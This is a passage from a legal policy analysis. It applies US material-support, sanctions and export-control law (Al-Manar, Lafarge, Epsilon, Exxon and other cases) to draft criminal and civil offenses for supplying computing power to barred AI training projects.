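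Federal agents arrested Iqbal in August 2006. Prosecutors first charged him under IEEPA, the main sanctions statute. TV Technology's *Brooklyn satellite operator could trigger First Amendment battle* described this as the first use of that law to block the transmission of information. The civil liberties group NYCLU objected that the statute appeared to exempt news communications. In November, prosecutors unsealed a broader, 11-count indictment that also named Elahwal. OODA Loop (2006) reported that each man could face up to 110 years in prison if convicted on all counts.

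The new indictment in *United States of America v. Javed Iqbal and Saleh Elahwal*, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, focused on what the men had done for the station. It alleged that Elahwal emailed Al-Manar an offer in September 2005 and signed a contract in Beirut that November. Al-Manar then sent HDTV four monthly payments of about $28,000, totaling $112,000. Prosecutors charged the satellite service and the supply of electronic equipment in separate counts. They also alleged that in April 2006, less than three weeks after the Treasury put Al-Manar itself on a sanctions list, Iqbal falsely told a satellite company in Virginia that HDTV had broadcast the channel by mistake.

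The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected them because they were helping to broadcast a television channel. They also alleged selective prosecution because the government had not charged American corporations that advertised on Al-Manar. Prosecutors replied that the case was about business dealings and that the men were free to speak in favor of Hezbollah, according to PEN America's *Say What You Like, Just Don't Say It Here*. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Man pleads guilty in Hezbollah TV case* reports that the judge rejected the free-speech defense in 2007 because the charges concerned the men's actions rather than the content of speech.

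Both men pleaded guilty in December 2008 to providing material support to Hezbollah, a crime then punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Elahwal admitted knowing that Hezbollah operated the station and had engaged in terrorism, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *New Jersey Man Pleads Guilty to Providing Material Support to Hizballah TV* (2008). The judge sentenced Iqbal to 69 months in prison. According to JTA's *Man sentenced for broadcasting Hezbollah TV in New York* (2009), Iqbal's lawyer said he carried Al-Manar to make money and did not support Hezbollah's ideology. Elahwal received 17 months, according to the Investigative Project on Terrorism's *US v. Iqbal, Javed*.

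The case shows that selling an ordinary technical service can be material support even when the terrorist group pays for it. Prosecutors did not have to connect the broadcasts to an attack or show that the men sympathized with Hezbollah. They could also treat service to Al-Manar as service to Hezbollah for the months before the station itself was listed. If a supplier offense followed this approach, a cloud company could be guilty of supplying a barred project by serving one of the project's divisions.

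But the case is limited as a precedent. Both men pleaded guilty, so no jury tested the government's account. The judge's ruling on free speech also came three years before *Holder*. The evidence of knowledge was unusually good, since the owners had dealt directly with the station rather than through a reseller. A cloud company would be easier to prosecute in one respect, because renting out chips doesn't usually involve delivering a particular customer's message to the public, as a satellite company does for a broadcaster.

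Prosecutors have also used the material-support law against a hardware reseller. In *Dual citizen indicted for using Lebanese business to support Hizballah*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia announced conspiracy charges against Ali Farhat, whose Lebanese company allegedly bought electronics in the United States and resold them to customers that included Al-Manar. The AI equivalent would be a distributor that bought chips and resold them to a barred project.

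### Free accounts, credits, maintenance and colocation

Companies also help customers obtain or use compute in ways that do not look like an ordinary sale or rental. The table applies the definition in § 2339A to a barred AI project, as if Congress had copied it unchanged and the supplier knew who the customer was.

| Form of supply | Would the definition cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free account with limited use of one chip | Yes | A service can be free, and there is no minimum amount |
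| Promotional credits for future computing | Yes | Credits are arguably intangible property, and honoring them is a service |
| Repairing chips the project already owns | Yes | Repair is a service, and spare parts are property |
| Colocation: housing the project's own machines | Yes | The operator provides a facility, power and cooling |
| A software update written for the project | Yes | The supplier coordinates its work with the project |
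| A software update that anyone can download | Probably not | The supplier acts independently of the project |

Free accounts show why a threshold would be useful. One H100 would need about 148 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a single free account poses almost no danger. A thousand accounts could in theory do the same work in 54 days, although chips without fast connections would train a large model poorly. A threshold should therefore apply to the combined compute of all the accounts that a supplier knows belong to the same customer.

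Suppose a cloud company gives a startup $1 million in credits in January, the government bars the startup in March, and the startup tries to spend the credits in April. The company provided the credits lawfully, but it provides a new service each time it honors them. It would therefore have to cancel the unspent credits in March, even if its contract promised that they would last all year. A statute could prevent a dispute by stating that the ban overrides such promises.

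Maintenance may be the most valuable addition to the offense for a government that wants to stop a project with its own data center. A ban on new sales doesn't affect chips already delivered, but chips fail, and a large cluster needs replacement parts and technical support. If the offense covered repairs, the seller would have to stop servicing chips it had already delivered. The effect would be gradual, however, and a project with spare parts and skilled engineers might finish training before it needed outside help. Lawmakers might exempt work that prevents fires or injuries.

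Colocation gives a supplier more immediate power over the project, because the operator can comply with the law by switching off the power. An operator that houses a barred project's machines provides electricity and cooling every day, so it would commit a continuing offense once it learned who the customer was. In the invented example, though, the operator houses machines for the cloud company, which rents them to the reseller, and the barred project is two more steps away. The *Holder* majority read the word "to" in § 2339B as requiring a connection between the service and the group. When the plaintiffs asked whether a relationship through an intermediary would be enough, the majority declined to answer because the question was hypothetical. A compute statute should expressly cover indirect supply, since otherwise the operator, the cloud company and the reseller could all argue that they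 had provided nothing to the project itself.

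## Should the crime depend on who the customer is or what the customer does?

Of the two material-support statutes, § 2339B makes the crime depend on who receives the support, and § 2339A makes it depend on what the support is for. A compute offense could follow either model or combine them.

### The two statutes, element by element

The table draws on the text in the U.S. Code and on Doyle's analysis.

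| Element | § 2339B | § 2339A |
|---|---|---|
| Who can commit it | Any person or company | Any person or company |
| Act | Providing material support, or attempting or conspiring to | The same, and also disguising the support's nature, location, source or ownership |
| Recipient | A listed foreign terrorist organization | Anyone |
| What the supplier must know | That it is supplying the organization, and that the organization is on the list or engages, or has engaged, in terrorism | That someone will use the support to prepare or commit a specified crime (intending this is also enough) |
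| Does an attack have to follow? | No | No |
| Maximum prison term | 20 years, or life if someone dies | 15 years, or life if someone dies |

Under § 2339B, a supplier to a group on the list of foreign terrorist organizations is guilty if it knows either that the group is listed or that the group commits terrorism. A supplier that knows about the listing is guilty even if it thinks the listing was a mistake. Doyle adds that prosecutors don't have to show that the supplier wanted to further the group's illegal activities.

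Liability under § 2339A depends more on the supplier's state of mind. Someone who sells a timer to a stranger, knowing that the stranger will put it in a bomb, is guilty even if neither belongs to any group, but someone who sells it to a known extremist, believing it is for an oven, is not. *U.S. v. Ullah and the Problem With the 'Lone Wolf'* (Beck, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) points out that prosecutors cannot use § 2339A without evidence of a specific crime that the support would serve.

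An offense under § 2339B is easier to prove than one under § 2339A but carries a longer maximum sentence, because Congress raised the § 2339B maximum from 15 to 20 years in 2015 and did not change the other. A compute statute could instead set the longer sentence for a supplier that knows its chips will train a forbidden model, since that supplier seems more blameworthy than one that knows only who the customer is.

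Section 2339B also lets the attorney general ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is about to supply a listed group. In a compute law, this power might be more useful than the prison term, because an injunction could stop a training run before it finished.

### How a group gets on the list, and why a defendant cannot contest it

The secretary of state may list a group after finding that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorism or retains the ability and intent to do so, and that its terrorism threatens US nationals or national security. The secretary notifies congressional leaders in secret and publishes the listing seven days later, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality*. The listing takes effect on publication, but the Treasury may order American banks to freeze the group's assets as soon as Congress has been notified, which can stop the group from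 moving its money during that week.

The group then has 30 days to challenge the listing in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court reviews the record that the State Department compiled, and the government may show it classified material that the group never sees. The court can overturn a listing that is arbitrary or that ignored the required procedure. But it will not decide whether the group threatens national security, as it explained in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State*, published by Refworld. In the same opinion, the court cited an earlier ruling that a foreign group without property or presence in the United States has no right to due process. The ACLU's *The "Foreign Terrorist Organization" Designation Scheme* criticizes this review as "highly limited".

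A supplier on trial has even less room to object to a listing. The U.S. Code's *Designation of foreign terrorist organizations* bars criminal defendants from challenging its validity. If the government later removes the group from the list, people who supplied it while it was listed can still be prosecuted. In 2002, a trial judge relied on a recent D.C. Circuit decision to dismiss an indictment, according to Counsel Stack's *Memorandum Order Granting Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Indictment*. But a federal appeals court upheld the bar in a later decision, available on Justia, as the full Fourth Circuit had already done.

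The argument for barring defendants from challenging a listing is that the crime consists of supplying a group while it is on the list. If each defendant could challenge the listing, juries might disagree about whether the same group belonged on the list, and suppliers could ignore any listing they expected to defeat. A defendant can still deny knowing who the recipient was. The drawback of the bar is that someone may go to prison for supplying a group that the government should never have listed.

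That drawback would be greater for AI. An American developer has property and a presence in the United States, so it would have due process rights that some foreign groups lack. Before listing it, the government would probably have to give it notice of the evidence and a chance to respond, and could delay these only in an emergency. A compute statute could give the developer a fast appeal and require suppliers to obey the list until the appeal is decided.

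### Sanctions, the Entity List and companies that listed parties own

Americans must freeze the property of people and organizations on OFAC's main sanctions list and generally may not deal with them. BIS's Entity List restricts only exports. An interdepartmental committee can add a foreign party to that list if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the party acts, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests.

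| | Terrorist organizations | OFAC's main list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Almost any property or service | Almost any dealing | Goods, software and technology under the EAR |
| Would it cover renting out chips in Virginia? | Yes | Yes | Ordinarily no |
| Does a listing extend to owned companies? | No fixed percentage | Yes, at 50 percent | Not while BIS's rule is suspended |

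Under the 50 percent rule, OFAC treats a company as sanctioned, even if no official has listed it, when sanctioned parties together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. Two sanctioned owners with 30 and 20 percent are enough. If a sanctioned project owns half of a holding company that owns half of a shell company, the rule also covers the shell, even though the project's share of it is only 25 percent.

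The rule depends on ownership, so it does not cover a company that a sanctioned person runs but owns only 49 percent of. OFAC would have to list that company by name. A supplier also has to find out who the owners are, which is difficult if a lawyer or an employee holds the shares on the project's behalf.

BIS adopted a similar rule for the Entity List in September 2025 but suspended it for a year that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the US and China. For now, a listed company's subsidiary doesn't automatically need the license that its parent would need, although other rules may still apply, including the headquarters test in § 744.24.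 If Congress wanted an ownership rule for barred AI projects to survive trade negotiations, it would have to put the rule in the statute so that an agency couldn't suspend it on its own.

### Lafarge: one set of payments, two kinds of law

Lafarge, a French cement company, built a plant in northern Syria for about $680 million and kept it open during the civil war by paying the armed groups that controlled the roads. According to the Justice Department's *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support*, Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary paid the Islamic State (ISIS) and the al-Nusrah Front about $5.92 million through intermediaries between August 2013 and October 2014.

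Some of the money was monthly "donations" that let employees and trucks pass checkpoints, and some went to suppliers under ISIS control. The company also agreed to pay ISIS 750 Syrian pounds for each ton of cement it sold. In return, it expected ISIS to block or tax competing cement from Turkey. Executives used personal email accounts, had intermediaries submit false invoices and backdated a contract to suggest that negotiations had stopped soon after a UN resolution against business with ISIS.

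In October 2022, Lafarge and the subsidiary pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to provide material support to listed terrorist organizations. It was the Justice Department's first such case against a corporation. The penalty was $777.78 million, about eleven times the subsidiary's revenue during the scheme. The fine made up $90.78 million of that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French cement firm admits Islamic State group payments, U.S. says* (2022), and the rest was forfeiture.

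The Justice Department described the executives' motives as mainly economic, but that was no defense. Prosecutors had to show that the defendants knew whom the companies were paying, and the evidence was strong. The Court of Cassation's *Appeal No 19-87.367* (2021), from the French proceedings, quotes minutes of a September 2013 company security meeting, which recorded that it was becoming hard to operate without negotiating with networks that the United States and international organizations classified as terrorist.

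A Paris court convicted Lafarge of financing terrorism and violating sanctions on April 13, 2026. *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that the court counted almost €5.6 million in payments to ISIS, al-Nusrah and Ahrar al-Sham, which the American charge did not name. The judges rejected the defense that the groups had extorted Lafarge, because the company could have closed the plant. They fined Lafarge €1.125 million for financing terrorism, the maximum, and imposed a sanctions fine of €4.57 million that it shares with four former executives. Former chief executive Bruno Lafont received six years in prison and his deputy Christian Herrault five, and both went to jail immediately. The company and eight other defendants have appealed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2026).

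French law reached these payments without relying on a list. In 2021, the Court of Cassation held that it is enough for the payer to know that a terrorist organization will use the money to commit a terrorist act, even if the payer does not want the act and it never happens. This rule resembles § 2339A. But the law firm Gide, in *Jugement Lafarge* (2026), objects that the Paris judges reduced the mental element to almost nothing by requiring only knowledge that the money was going to terrorist groups. If Gide is right, the crime depended in practice on who received the money, even though the law defines it by what the recipient does.

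The same shift would be riskier for compute. A court might reasonably infer that money paid to ISIS will help it commit violence. But AI developers use chips for many lawful purposes, so a customer's past training of an illegal model does not establish that it will use its next rental to train another.

### Would a list or a conduct test work better for compute?

A list of prohibited customers gives suppliers clear notice. A small reseller can check a name against it in seconds, and a cloud company can screen every new account automatically. Nobody has to inspect the customer's code or decide whether its model is dangerous. Prosecutors benefit too, because a jury can easily understand a published list.

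The main weakness of a list is that officials may update it too slowly. In the invented example, the project could pass the draft treaty's limit in 27 days. If officials took five weeks to find and list a new shell company, the training run would already be over the limit, although officials might still stop the rest of it. An ownership rule would help, and the offense should also cover anyone acting for a listed project. Even then, a supplier that did not know about the connection would not be guilty.

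*Ullah*, the case that Beck and colleagues discuss, shows another weakness in § 2339B. Akayed Ullah set off a bomb in a New York subway station in 2017 on behalf of ISIS, though he had never been in contact with the group. On April 21, 2026, the Second Circuit overturned his § 2339B conviction but left his life sentence in place. The majority held that a "service" must have some connection to the listed organization and that following its public calls for violence was not enough. Filling a customer's orders is a much closer connection, so a company that deals directly with a barred project would gain little from the ruling. A cloud company that deals only with a reseller might cite it, which is another reason for a compute statute to cover indirect supply explicitly.

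A conduct test would apply on the first day of a rental, even if the customer was a shell company registered that morning. It would also leave a listed developer free to rent chips for email or weather forecasting. But the test depends on what customers do with the chips, which suppliers rarely see. A cloud company can use its billing data to estimate how much computing a customer did, but not to tell whether the customer was training one large model, training many small ones or running a finished model for the public.

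A law that treated the size of a rental as proof of its purpose would threaten companies with large, lawful customers. But if the law required actual knowledge of the training run, many suppliers would escape liability because nobody had told them about it. A numerical limit reduces this problem because the supplier needs to know only how large the run will be. That is easier to judge than whether a model has a military purpose, which the May 2025 export guidance requires suppliers to judge.

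### Can prosecutors stretch a conduct test to cover protest?

The best-known criticism of § 2339A concerns its use against protesters. A gunman wounded a police officer on July 4, 2025, during a protest at the Prairieland immigration detention center in Texas. That September, President Trump signed an order designating antifa, a loose antifascist movement, as a domestic terrorist organization. Section 2339B covers only foreign organizations, so prosecutors charged protesters under § 2339A.

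Just Security's *How a Broadly Defined Counterterrorism Statute Could Be Abused*, written during the trial, argues that the danger lies in the design of § 2339A. Prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist motive, and the crimes it lists include damaging government property, which can mean spray-painting a building. The article warns that "material support" could conceivably cover sharing a car to a protest. Congress originally barred investigations based only on activity that the First Amendment protects, but repealed that clause in 1996. The Justice Department's headquarters review of material-support charges also appears to have weakened.

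In June 2026, a judge sentenced eight defendants to a combined 450 years in prison, including 100 years for Benjamin Song, whom the jury convicted of attempted murder. In the Justice Department's *Leader of Antifa Cell Members in North Texas Sentenced to 100 Years* (2026), the local U.S. attorney said the shooting, vandalism and explosives "were a far cry from a peaceful protest". Critics have focused on Daniel Sanchez-Estrada's 30-year sentence, which the headline of Sledge's *Prairieland Defendant Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison for Moving a Box* (2026) attributes to moving a box of antifascist magazines. But the eight cases also involved obstruction charges, so his sentence alone does not show how far § 2339A extends. At least four defendants are appealing, according to Osibamowo's *At least 4 Prairieland ICE shooting defendants to appeal convictions* (2026).

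Just Security accepts that the charges had a plausible basis if the government's account was true. It also defends other uses of § 2339A, including the prosecutions of men who plotted to attack the power grid and of a soldier who gave a neo-Nazi group information to help it murder members of his unit. The mental element also protects the driver in the carpool example, who is guilty only if she knows or intends that her passengers will commit a specified crime. That is a good defense at trial, but it is less help to someone whom agents investigate for months or who pleads guilty to avoid a terrorism sentence.

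A compute offense could avoid much of this problem by naming one crime, such as training a model above a fixed limit. Vague wording such as "dangerous AI research" would bring the problem back, since a prosecutor could threaten a company for hosting a university lab or a critic of the government. Congress could also require approval from Justice Department headquarters and restore the protection it repealed in 1996. A list would still allow political abuse, because officials could list a developer they disliked, and its suppliers would have to stop serving it before any court had ruled.

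### Three draft offenses

A designation-based offense could read:

> It is a crime to provide AI computing above the threshold, directly or through others, to a project on the official list, to a company at least half owned by listed projects, or to anyone acting for a listed project, knowing that the computing will go to one of them.

The threshold could be the one in the November 2026 export rule, which the 2,000 H100s exceed. A conduct-based offense could read:

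> It is a crime to provide AI computing to anyone, directly or through others, knowing or intending that someone will use it for a training run that the law forbids.

A combined offense would allow either route to a conviction:

> It is a crime to provide AI computing, directly or through others, if the supplier (a) knows that computing above the threshold will go to a listed project, a company at least half owned by listed projects, or anyone acting for a listed project, or (b) knows or intends that someone will use the computing for a forbidden training run.

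To apply these to the invented example, suppose the law forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The project is on the list and owns 60 percent of the shell company, which is not on the list. The shell's director knows the whole plan. She tells the reseller that the project owns most of the shell but claims the chips are for weather forecasting. Before the rental starts, the shell's engineers tell the cloud company's managers that they plan a training run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but they don't reveal whom they work for. The data-center operator knows only that it houses the cloud company's machines.

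| Party | Designation-based | Conduct-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell company | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Reseller | Guilty: knows who owns the shell | Not guilty: believes the forecasting story | Guilty |
| Cloud company | Not guilty: does not know whose project it is | Guilty: knows about the training run | Guilty |
| Data-center operator | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

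If the project were not yet on the list, nobody would be guilty under the designation-based offense, but the shell and the cloud company would still be guilty under the conduct-based one. If the chips really were for forecasting, only the reseller and the shell would be guilty, and only under the designation-based or combined offense. A legislature could instead require both a listed customer and a forbidden use. That would protect suppliers best, but on the original facts only the shell would be guilty, and it is the party most likely to have no assets or staff within reach.

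The combined offense therefore seems the best model for stopping a project, provided that the forbidden use is defined by a numerical limit and the list allows a prompt appeal. It would still not cover the operator, which supplies the building and power without knowing about the project. The government could change that by sending the operator a notice that identified the machines and the listed project using them. If the operator then kept the power on, it would be knowingly supplying a barred project.

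## How do sanctions laws separate an honest mistake from a crime?

The draft offenses above would punish a supplier based on what it knew about its customer or the customer's plans. Under IEEPA, a supplier may owe a fine even if it knew none of this, and it may not have committed a crime even if it knew whom it was serving.

### Two penalties for the same act

Section 1705 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* makes it unlawful to violate any order, regulation or license issued under IEEPA, or to attempt, conspire in or cause a violation. OFAC can impose a civil penalty for any of these acts without proving fault, unless the regulation requires it. The maximum for each violation is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC (2025) raised the fixed sum to $377,700 for inflation, and that figure still applies in December 2026 because OMB canceled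 the 2026 increase (*Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

For a willful violation, the maximum criminal penalty is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

Suppose an IEEPA regulation forbade all supply to the barred project in the invented example. The $10 million rental would expose the cloud company to a civil penalty of up to $20 million, whether OFAC counted it as one violation or as ten, one for each $1 million invoice. The $1 million criminal fine is much smaller, although a general federal law lets courts fine an offender up to twice the gain or loss from a crime. So the civil penalty may cost a company more than the criminal one, and the threat of prison matters mainly to its managers.

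The export-control statute, section 4819 of the same title, has a similar structure.

| | IEEPA, § 1705 | Export controls, § 4819 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil maximum per violation | $377,700 or twice the transaction | About $374,000 or twice the transaction |
| Does the section require a hearing before a civil penalty? | No | Yes, on the record |
| Criminal maximum | $1 million and 20 years | $1 million and 20 years |
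| Mental state for the crime | Willfulness | Willfulness |
| Other penalties in the section | None | Loss of licenses and export rights; forfeiture after conviction |
| Time limit | Ten years | None in the section, so the general five-year limits apply |

Congress added the ten-year limit to IEEPA in April 2024. It covers civil and criminal cases, and OFAC can meet it by sending the company a notice of the proposed penalty. A long limit suits a crime of supplying compute, because investigators may need years to trace a shell company's owners. But it also leaves an honest supplier exposed to legal action long after the rental has ended and the staff who approved it have left.

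Two features of the export statute would be useful in a compute law. Under the U.S. Code, a person convicted of a violation forfeits property used to commit it. If a similar clause covered illegal rentals, the cloud company could lose its 2,000 H100s, worth $60 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The statute also treats statements to the Commerce Department as continuing, so a company that described its customers in a license application must correct the description as soon as it receives information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to a change. A similar duty would help when a supplier learns on day 50 of a rental that its customer is a front.

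The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA was $10,000 until March 2006, when Congress raised it to $50,000. In October 2007 Congress raised it again, to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction. The courts that first accepted liability without fault were mostly considering small fines, and a $20 million penalty for an honest mistake is harder to defend by their reasoning.

### What prosecutors must prove to show willfulness

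The usual definition of willfulness comes from *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a Supreme Court case about a man who sold guns without a federal license. Bryan had other people buy pistols for him in Ohio, promised to file off the serial numbers and resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners known for drug dealing. Prosecutors had no evidence that he knew about the licensing law. The Court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had shown that he knew his conduct was unlawful and did not have to show that he knew which law he was breaking.

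Four years earlier, in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Court had required prosecutors to prove more. Ratzlaf knew that banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government, and he split up his transactions to avoid those reports. The Court held that prosecutors also had to prove he knew that splitting them was illegal. People may have innocent reasons for keeping their finances private, so avoiding the reports did not by itself show that he knew he was breaking the law. Congress dropped the willfulness requirement for that offense later in 1994.

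In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Mousavi* (2010), Seyed Mousavi, a California businessman, argued for applying the stricter approach to sanctions law. He had agreed to help a Kuwaiti company bid for a mobile phone license in Iran and set up a bank and a leasing company there. The contract promised him $50,000, and prosecutors traced $45,040 in transfers to his personal account. He argued that the embargo was so technical that the government had to prove he knew he needed a license from OFAC.

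The judges rejected this argument. They noted that even *Ratzlaf* did not require knowledge of a particular section of the law, and held that under IEEPA the government must prove only that the defendant knew he was acting unlawfully. The jury could infer this from the fact that Mousavi had left the Kuwaiti money off his tax return and had arranged Iranian travel through third countries because the embargo ruled out direct flights. The court also held that an agreement to provide future services violated the embargo, even though Mousavi's client was Kuwaiti.

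If a compute law followed *Mousavi*, a sales manager who knew that serving the barred project was illegal could be convicted even if she had never heard of the licensing procedure. An honest belief that the rental was legal would still protect her. Under section 2339B, that belief would not protect her if she knew the recipient was on the list.

Official warnings are often the best evidence of willfulness. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Hajavi* (2025) concerned Jalal Hajavi, a Florida dealer in construction equipment. In August 2014, a BIS agent spent about 45 minutes explaining to him that he could not send American goods to the United Arab Emirates for resale to Iran. Hajavi replied that, being from Iran, he knew he could not ship there. Sixteen months later, he bought a drill in Kentucky for an Iranian buyer and invoiced it to a trading company in the Emirates. The drill reached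 Iran in February 2016.

Hajavi argued at trial that the jury had to find he was "specifically aware" of the regulations on reexports. The judge instead told jurors they had to find that he knew of the prohibitions on exporting and reexporting goods to Iran, but not that he had read the regulations. The appeals court approved that instruction and upheld his convictions, for which he had received 24 months in prison. The opinion is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later panels, but other courts have reasoned similarly. In *United States v. Homa International Trading Corp.* (2004), the Second Circuit relied partly on the fact that the defendant's bank had twice refused suspicious transfers and OFAC had written after each refusal.

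The notice to a data-center operator described earlier could work the same way if it also cited the law. One letter would then establish the operator's knowledge and provide most of the proof of willfulness.

Virgil Griffith's case shows that supplying only expertise can bring a severe criminal penalty. Griffith, an American programmer who worked for the Ethereum Foundation, asked the State Department for permission to attend a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea. The department refused, but he went anyway in April 2019 and spoke about blockchain technology. Prosecutors said he and others explained how North Korea could use the technology to launder money and evade sanctions. In September 2021 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA, and in April 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

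Because of the refusal, Griffith could not easily present the trip as an honest mistake. Under an IEEPA-style ban on services, an engineer who only advised a barred project could also go to prison, though the free-speech objections discussed earlier would apply.

### How careful must a supplier be when it sells through a distributor?

OFAC cannot always punish without proof of fault, because some of its regulations include a mental element. For example, the rule on exports to Iran forbids Americans to send goods to someone in another country if they know, or have "reason to know", that the goods are intended specifically for Iran.

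*Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (D.C. Circuit, 2017) concerned a California wholesaler of car stereos that sent 39 shipments worth about $3.4 million to Asra, a distributor in Dubai, between 2008 and 2012. OFAC concluded that the goods were meant for Iran and fined Epsilon $4,073,000. Epsilon argued that nobody had shown its products reached Iran.

The court held that Epsilon broke the rule when it shipped the goods with reason to know where Asra meant to send them, whether or not they arrived. Judge Thomas Griffith compared this to mailing your brother a birthday card, which you have sent even if it hasn't reached him yet. The court also rejected the claim that the rule has a safe harbor for goods that pass through a distributor's general inventory.

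Most of the evidence was online. Asra's English-language website described its success in the Iranian market and listed dealers only in Iran. Epsilon had copied photographs from that site into a gallery labeled "Iran" on its own website. The judges agreed that Epsilon had reason to know where the first 34 shipments were going. A court reviewing OFAC's findings asks only whether substantial evidence supports them, which is a lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, or even proof that something is more likely than not.

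The court treated the last five shipments differently because OFAC gave no adequate reason for disregarding emails between Asra's manager and Epsilon about a new shop in Dubai. An Epsilon co-owner had told the manager that the city's market was "all yours". The court sent that part of the case back, along with the whole penalty calculation. OFAC had classed the five shipments as egregious because it had already warned Epsilon about a package sent to Tehran. They were worth $35,629 in total but accounted for $1.25 million of the fine. Epsilon settled in 2018 for $1.5 million.

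A compute law with the same standard would protect the cloud company in the invented example if the Singapore reseller had many ordinary customers and gave a believable account of this customer. The company would be liable if the reseller's website named the barred project as its main client, even if nobody at the company had read the website. The outcome is less clear for resellers that serve both barred and lawful projects. Under OFAC's guidance, a seller can have reason to know if its buyer deals "exclusively or predominately" with Iran, but the court declined to decide whether dealing mostly with Iran is enough on its own.

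### Can the government fine someone under an unclear rule?

A supplier may also know every fact about a transaction and still be unable to tell whether the law forbids it. In May 2014, Exxon made eight agreements with Rosneft, a Russian oil company, whose president, Igor Sechin, signed them. The Treasury had put Sechin on its sanctions list but had not listed Rosneft. OFAC fined Exxon $2 million on the theory that Sechin's signature was a service Exxon had received from him.

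In *Exxon Mobil Corporation et al v. Mnuchin et al* (2019), Judge Jane Boyle of the Northern District of Texas canceled the penalty. Constitutional due process requires an agency to give fair notice of what it forbids. In Boyle's circuit, a company acting in good faith must be able to identify the rule with "ascertainable certainty". The regulations did not explain whether a company receives a service when a listed person signs a contract on someone else's behalf. White House officials had said that they were targeting Sechin's personal assets, not the companies he managed. OFAC had published a warning about contracts signed by listed officials in Burma, but it did not issue similar guidance for the Russian sanctions until August 2014, after Exxon had closed its deals.

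The government pointed out that Exxon could have asked OFAC. Boyle agreed that this weighed against the company, but ruled that OFAC still had to make the rule clear. Her ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, as JD Supra's *Court Vacates $2 Million OFAC Penalty* notes.

Fair notice could be a serious problem for a compute law because many of its terms would be new. For example, BIS has yet to settle how its November 2026 threshold counts unrelated customers in one data center. An operator that BIS fined before then would have a good fair-notice argument under *Exxon*. Lawmakers could avoid such disputes by putting the counting method in the statute and giving suppliers a binding answer within a few days of a request. A supplier that chose not to ask would have a weaker excuse.

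### Why IEEPA does not fit an American project

IEEPA requires a declared emergency over a largely foreign threat. To freeze property or forbid dealings in it, the president must also find that a foreign country or foreign national has some interest in that property.

A foreign project can meet these conditions. The Shanghai developer that uses chips in Virginia and a London developer with no Chinese parent both have an interest in their rental contracts. If the president declared an emergency over foreign superintelligence projects and listed both developers, American suppliers would have to stop serving them. This would close two of the main gaps in BIS's remote-access rule without new legislation.

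Neither condition holds for a developer in Ohio that has American owners and rents American chips. A foreign link can bring an American organization within the law. In 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity, after finding that it acted for Hamas. The government might look for a similar link in an AI developer's foreign investors or lenders. But an investor with a small stake does not make a company an agent of a foreign power, and this approach would not reach developers without foreign money.

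IEEPA is also an unstable basis for a permanent ban. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, so a new president could end the ban by doing nothing. The statute's exemption for information would also cause disputes over whether it covers models and their output. Congress could instead use its power to regulate interstate commerce to pass an ordinary statute with the same penalties. That statute would require neither an emergency nor a foreign owner.

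### Should a compute law use both kinds of penalty?

The best argument for copying both the criminal and civil tiers is that most illegal supply will probably come from careless companies rather than criminal ones. Prosecutors can bring only a few cases, and each requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of what particular people knew. A civil agency can handle the rest. If the law punished only knowing supply, a cloud company would have a reason to ask its customers as little as possible. Fines that apply regardless of what the company knew would weaken that incentive.

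Having two tiers also lets officials warn a supplier after a first mistake, fine it after a second and prosecute the people who continue. OFAC's treatment of Epsilon and BIS's visit to Hajavi each followed part of this sequence.

But a fine imposed regardless of fault encourages care only where care could have prevented the violation. Front companies are designed to deceive suppliers. Willkie (2025) describes charges against a man named Ostovari, who allegedly obtained computer processors and other equipment for his company in Iran. According to prosecutors, he used two front companies in the Emirates to hide the destination of some goods from American suppliers. If such a supplier made every reasonable check and found nothing, a large fine would only encourage it to avoid unfamiliar customers or charge them more.

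The fixed maximum is also most disproportionate for small deals. Renting eight H100s for a day at $2 per chip-hour costs $384. The $377,700 maximum is nearly a thousand times that price, though the rental would contribute almost nothing to a large training run. For the $10 million rental, which could complete such a run, the maximum is only twice the price.

This concern is already before a court. Arnold & Porter's *OFAC Imposes $7.1 Million Penalty on Gracetown, Inc. for Sanctions Violations* (2025) describes a fine against a New York property manager that accepted 24 payments linked to Oleg Deripaska, a sanctioned Russian businessman. In its lawsuit, covered in the law firm's *Gracetown, Inc. Challenges OFAC’s $7.1 Million Penalty in Court* (2026), Gracetown says the payments totaled $31,250, so the fine was about 228 times what it received. Gracetown calls the fine unconstitutionally excessive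 for an administrative oversight, but OFAC had expressly warned it about Deripaska in April 2018, so it is a poor example of a blameless company.

Gracetown also objects that OFAC fined it without an impartial hearing or a jury. The jury argument weakened in June 2026, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to Federal Communications Commission fines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). That ruling may not settle the matter for OFAC, which works under a different statute. A compute law could avoid part of the dispute by requiring a hearing on the record, as the export statute does.

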